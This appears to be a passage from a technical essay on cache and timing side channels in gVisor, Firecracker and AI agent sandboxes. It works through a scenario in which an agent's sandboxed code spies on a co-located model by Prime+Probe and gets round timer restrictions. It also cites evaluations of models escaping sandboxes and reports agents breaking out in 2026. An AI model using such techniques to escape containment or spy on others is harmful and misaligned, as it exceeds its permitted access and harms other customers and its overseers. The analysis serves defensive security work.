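According to gVisor's *Security Model*, gVisor generally does not protect against hardware side channels and relies on the host to do so. The Sentry can refuse or imitate a system call, but a program can time its own memory accesses without making one. The document advises users to keep the host's kernel and firmware up to date.

gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* follows the same division of responsibility. The project normally assigns a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability, only if the flaw would not occur in another sandbox, and its list of issue types has no entry for side channels. A covert channel between two sandboxes could arguably count as data exfiltration, which is on the list. But the channel would work just as well between ordinary containers, so it would not qualify.

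Sharing files between sandboxes can increase the risk of timing attacks. gVisor's *Resource Model* explains that several sandboxes may map the same host file and so share physical memory, and warns that this does not rule out side channels. Flush+Reload requires such shared memory.

Amazon had the more ambitious goal of running customers' functions on the same hardware without leaking information, even through covert channels. Agache and colleagues advise operators to turn on the kernel's protections against Spectre and related attacks, stop the kernel from merging identical pages of memory, and avoid sharing files. They also recommend switching off *simultaneous multithreading* (SMT), which lets two threads run on one core at the same time. Amazon does all this in Lambda. The paper recommends avoiding shared files as a defense against both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, but Prime+Probe doesn't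 need shared files.

Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tested how much of this protection comes from Firecracker itself. They ran published demonstration attacks on an Intel server, first between ordinary programs and then between Firecracker virtual machines. Some of the attacks were forms of Spectre, and others read data that another program had left in small buffers inside a processor core.

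The virtual machines made little difference. One of the buffer attacks, a variant of an attack called Medusa, worked between virtual machines but not between ordinary programs. The Linux kernel can block this attack by overwriting the buffers when it switches programs. Most versions of Linux do so by default, but Amazon did not mention this setting in its advice, and switching off SMT did not stop the attack. One form of Spectre also leaked data with the recommended protections on and SMT off, as long as the attacker and the victim took turns on the same core.

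Amazon replied that other measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker provides no such security by itself and planned to update its advice. The experiments support this narrower claim about Firecracker better than they support a warning about Lambda, because the victims were demonstration programs and the researchers kept older processor firmware. Updating it would have disabled a feature that some of the attacks needed.

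Switching off SMT is also the part of the advice that most reduces computing capacity. Weissman and colleagues cite a loss of up to 30 percent of a processor's computing power, so a company that sells short tasks could serve correspondingly fewer customers. The makers of Flatcar, a version of Linux for running containers, leave SMT on by default for compatibility, although they say software cannot fully stop two groups of attacks on affected Intel processors while SMT is on. An operator who installs a sandbox on a standard system may therefore have less protection than Amazon recommends.

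### Threat models that leave timing out

The makers of agent sandboxes mostly exclude side channels from their threat models. Wang and Zheng put both side channels and kernel flaws out of scope. Gondolin, a sandbox built on virtual machines, lists timing and cache channels between the host and the virtual machine among its non-goals. SmolVM, a microVM sandbox, is for local development and trusted environments, and needs additional security controls before several customers can share it, according to its *Security model*.

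Union.ai's *Security model* states that none of the company's sandboxes addresses timing, cache or Spectre attacks, and that anyone who needs a defence against them needs "hardware partitioning, not a sandbox". For hostile code from several customers, it recommends gVisor with a separate environment for each customer and no network access. Blocking the network removes timers that depend on messages to a server, but leaves the cycle counter and threads available as timers.

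Excluding side channels is easier to justify on a developer's own computer, where there are no other customers. But the sandbox may still run beside a browser, a password manager or a local language model. Ordinary file rules can help. For example, denying the sandboxed code access to the model file stops Gao and colleagues' attack on local models, whatever clocks the code can read.

Research on agent sandboxes has largely dealt with risks other than side channels. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers into 17 categories, none of them for side channels. One category covers a different timing problem, races in which an attacker changes something, such as a file, after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Rashidi's search terms may partly explain the gap, since they included "sandbox" and "access control"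 but no term for caches or side channels.

Some evaluations in the collection test whether AI models can break out of sandboxes by themselves. *SandboxEscapeBench* gives models containers deliberately weakened by misconfigurations, excessive privileges, kernel flaws or mistakes in the software that manages containers. Rashidi reports that capable models could find and exploit these weaknesses. Success on these tasks does not show whether a model could build an eviction set or recover a key from noisy measurements. A model could start from published demonstration programs like those that Weissman and colleagues used, but it would have to adapt them to an unfamiliar processor and to noise from other customers.

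Agents broke out of sandboxes in 2026. Prasakis attributes the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, to a chain of vulnerabilities and does not mention timing.

### An agent beside another customer's model

Suppose a provider runs an agent's code in a Firecracker virtual machine with two virtual processors, and runs another customer's language model in a second virtual machine on different cores of the same physical processor. The provider follows Amazon's advice, so the two machines share no files or merged memory, and Flush+Reload fails. Prime+Probe on the last-level cache is still possible.

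Suppose also that the model produces a token every 10 ms and that checking one cache set takes 1 µs. With the cycle counter, the agent's code can check a set up to 10,000 times per token. If the model runs on the main processor and reads 1 gigabyte of *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) for each token, about 15.6 million 64-byte cache lines pass through the cache. Spread evenly over 57,344 sets, as on the servers that Zhao and colleagues attacked, that is about 270 lines per set, so the weights disturb fewer than 3 percent of the checks. A token lookup in the same set could stand out if the attacker knew roughly when to look.

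Now the provider intercepts rdtsc and returns a time that advances in steps of 100 µs. This also affects harmless software, because operating systems use the cycle counter to keep time, as Oxide's *Live Migration and Monotonic Time* explains. The hostile code starts a counting thread on its second virtual processor to use as a clock. The attacker has to do some extra work to calibrate it, but the attack then continues much as before, at a similar rate.

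The provider then allows only one virtual processor, so the counting thread no longer works and the code has to amplify each result until the coarse clock registers it. At 180 µs per check, the speed of the improved tree loop, the code can make about 55 checks per token. Roughly five lines of weights now pass through the set during each check. If they arrive at random, they disturb the set in more than 99 percent of the checks, and the code can't distinguish the lookup from the noise.

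That protection depends on the victim. If the weights are on a GPU and the main processor does only the token lookup, the set may be idle most of the time, and 55 checks could be enough to notice a lookup. The attacker could also try Katzman and colleagues' Prime+Store, though their recordings were much shorter than the time between two tokens.

Giving each customer its own cores stops the form of Spectre that Weissman and colleagues found when customers took turns on a core. It does not stop Prime+Probe in this example, because the two customers already use different cores and the only cache they share is the last-level cache. Dividing that cache would stop Prime+Probe, but the customers would still share the memory bus. If the provider moves the model to another server, the agent's code can keep its cycle counter, because the time its memory accesses take no longer depends on what the model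 does. Anyone who can send the model questions can still time its answers.

Moving sandboxes regularly is a weaker substitute. Lambda replaces each virtual machine after at most 12 hours, which can be far longer than Zhao and colleagues needed for their cache attack.

The cost of separate servers depends on how finely the provider separates its customers. Agache and colleagues describe sharing as a statistical bet that unrelated jobs will not all be busy at once. Suppose that each of *N* jobs uses one unit of processor time on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. To have enough capacity 99.99 percent of the time, a server needs about

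*N* + 3.7√*N* units, or 1 + 3.7/√*N* per job.

This is 1.37 units per job for 100 jobs and 1.12 for 1,000. A provider with enough agent sandboxes to fill whole servers therefore loses little by keeping them off the servers that run models. Agents from different customers still share hardware, though. Giving each customer a separate server is more expensive, because one customer's jobs tend to be busy at the same time. If their loads all rise and fall together, the jobs behave like a single job, and the server needs capacity for 4.7 times its average load.
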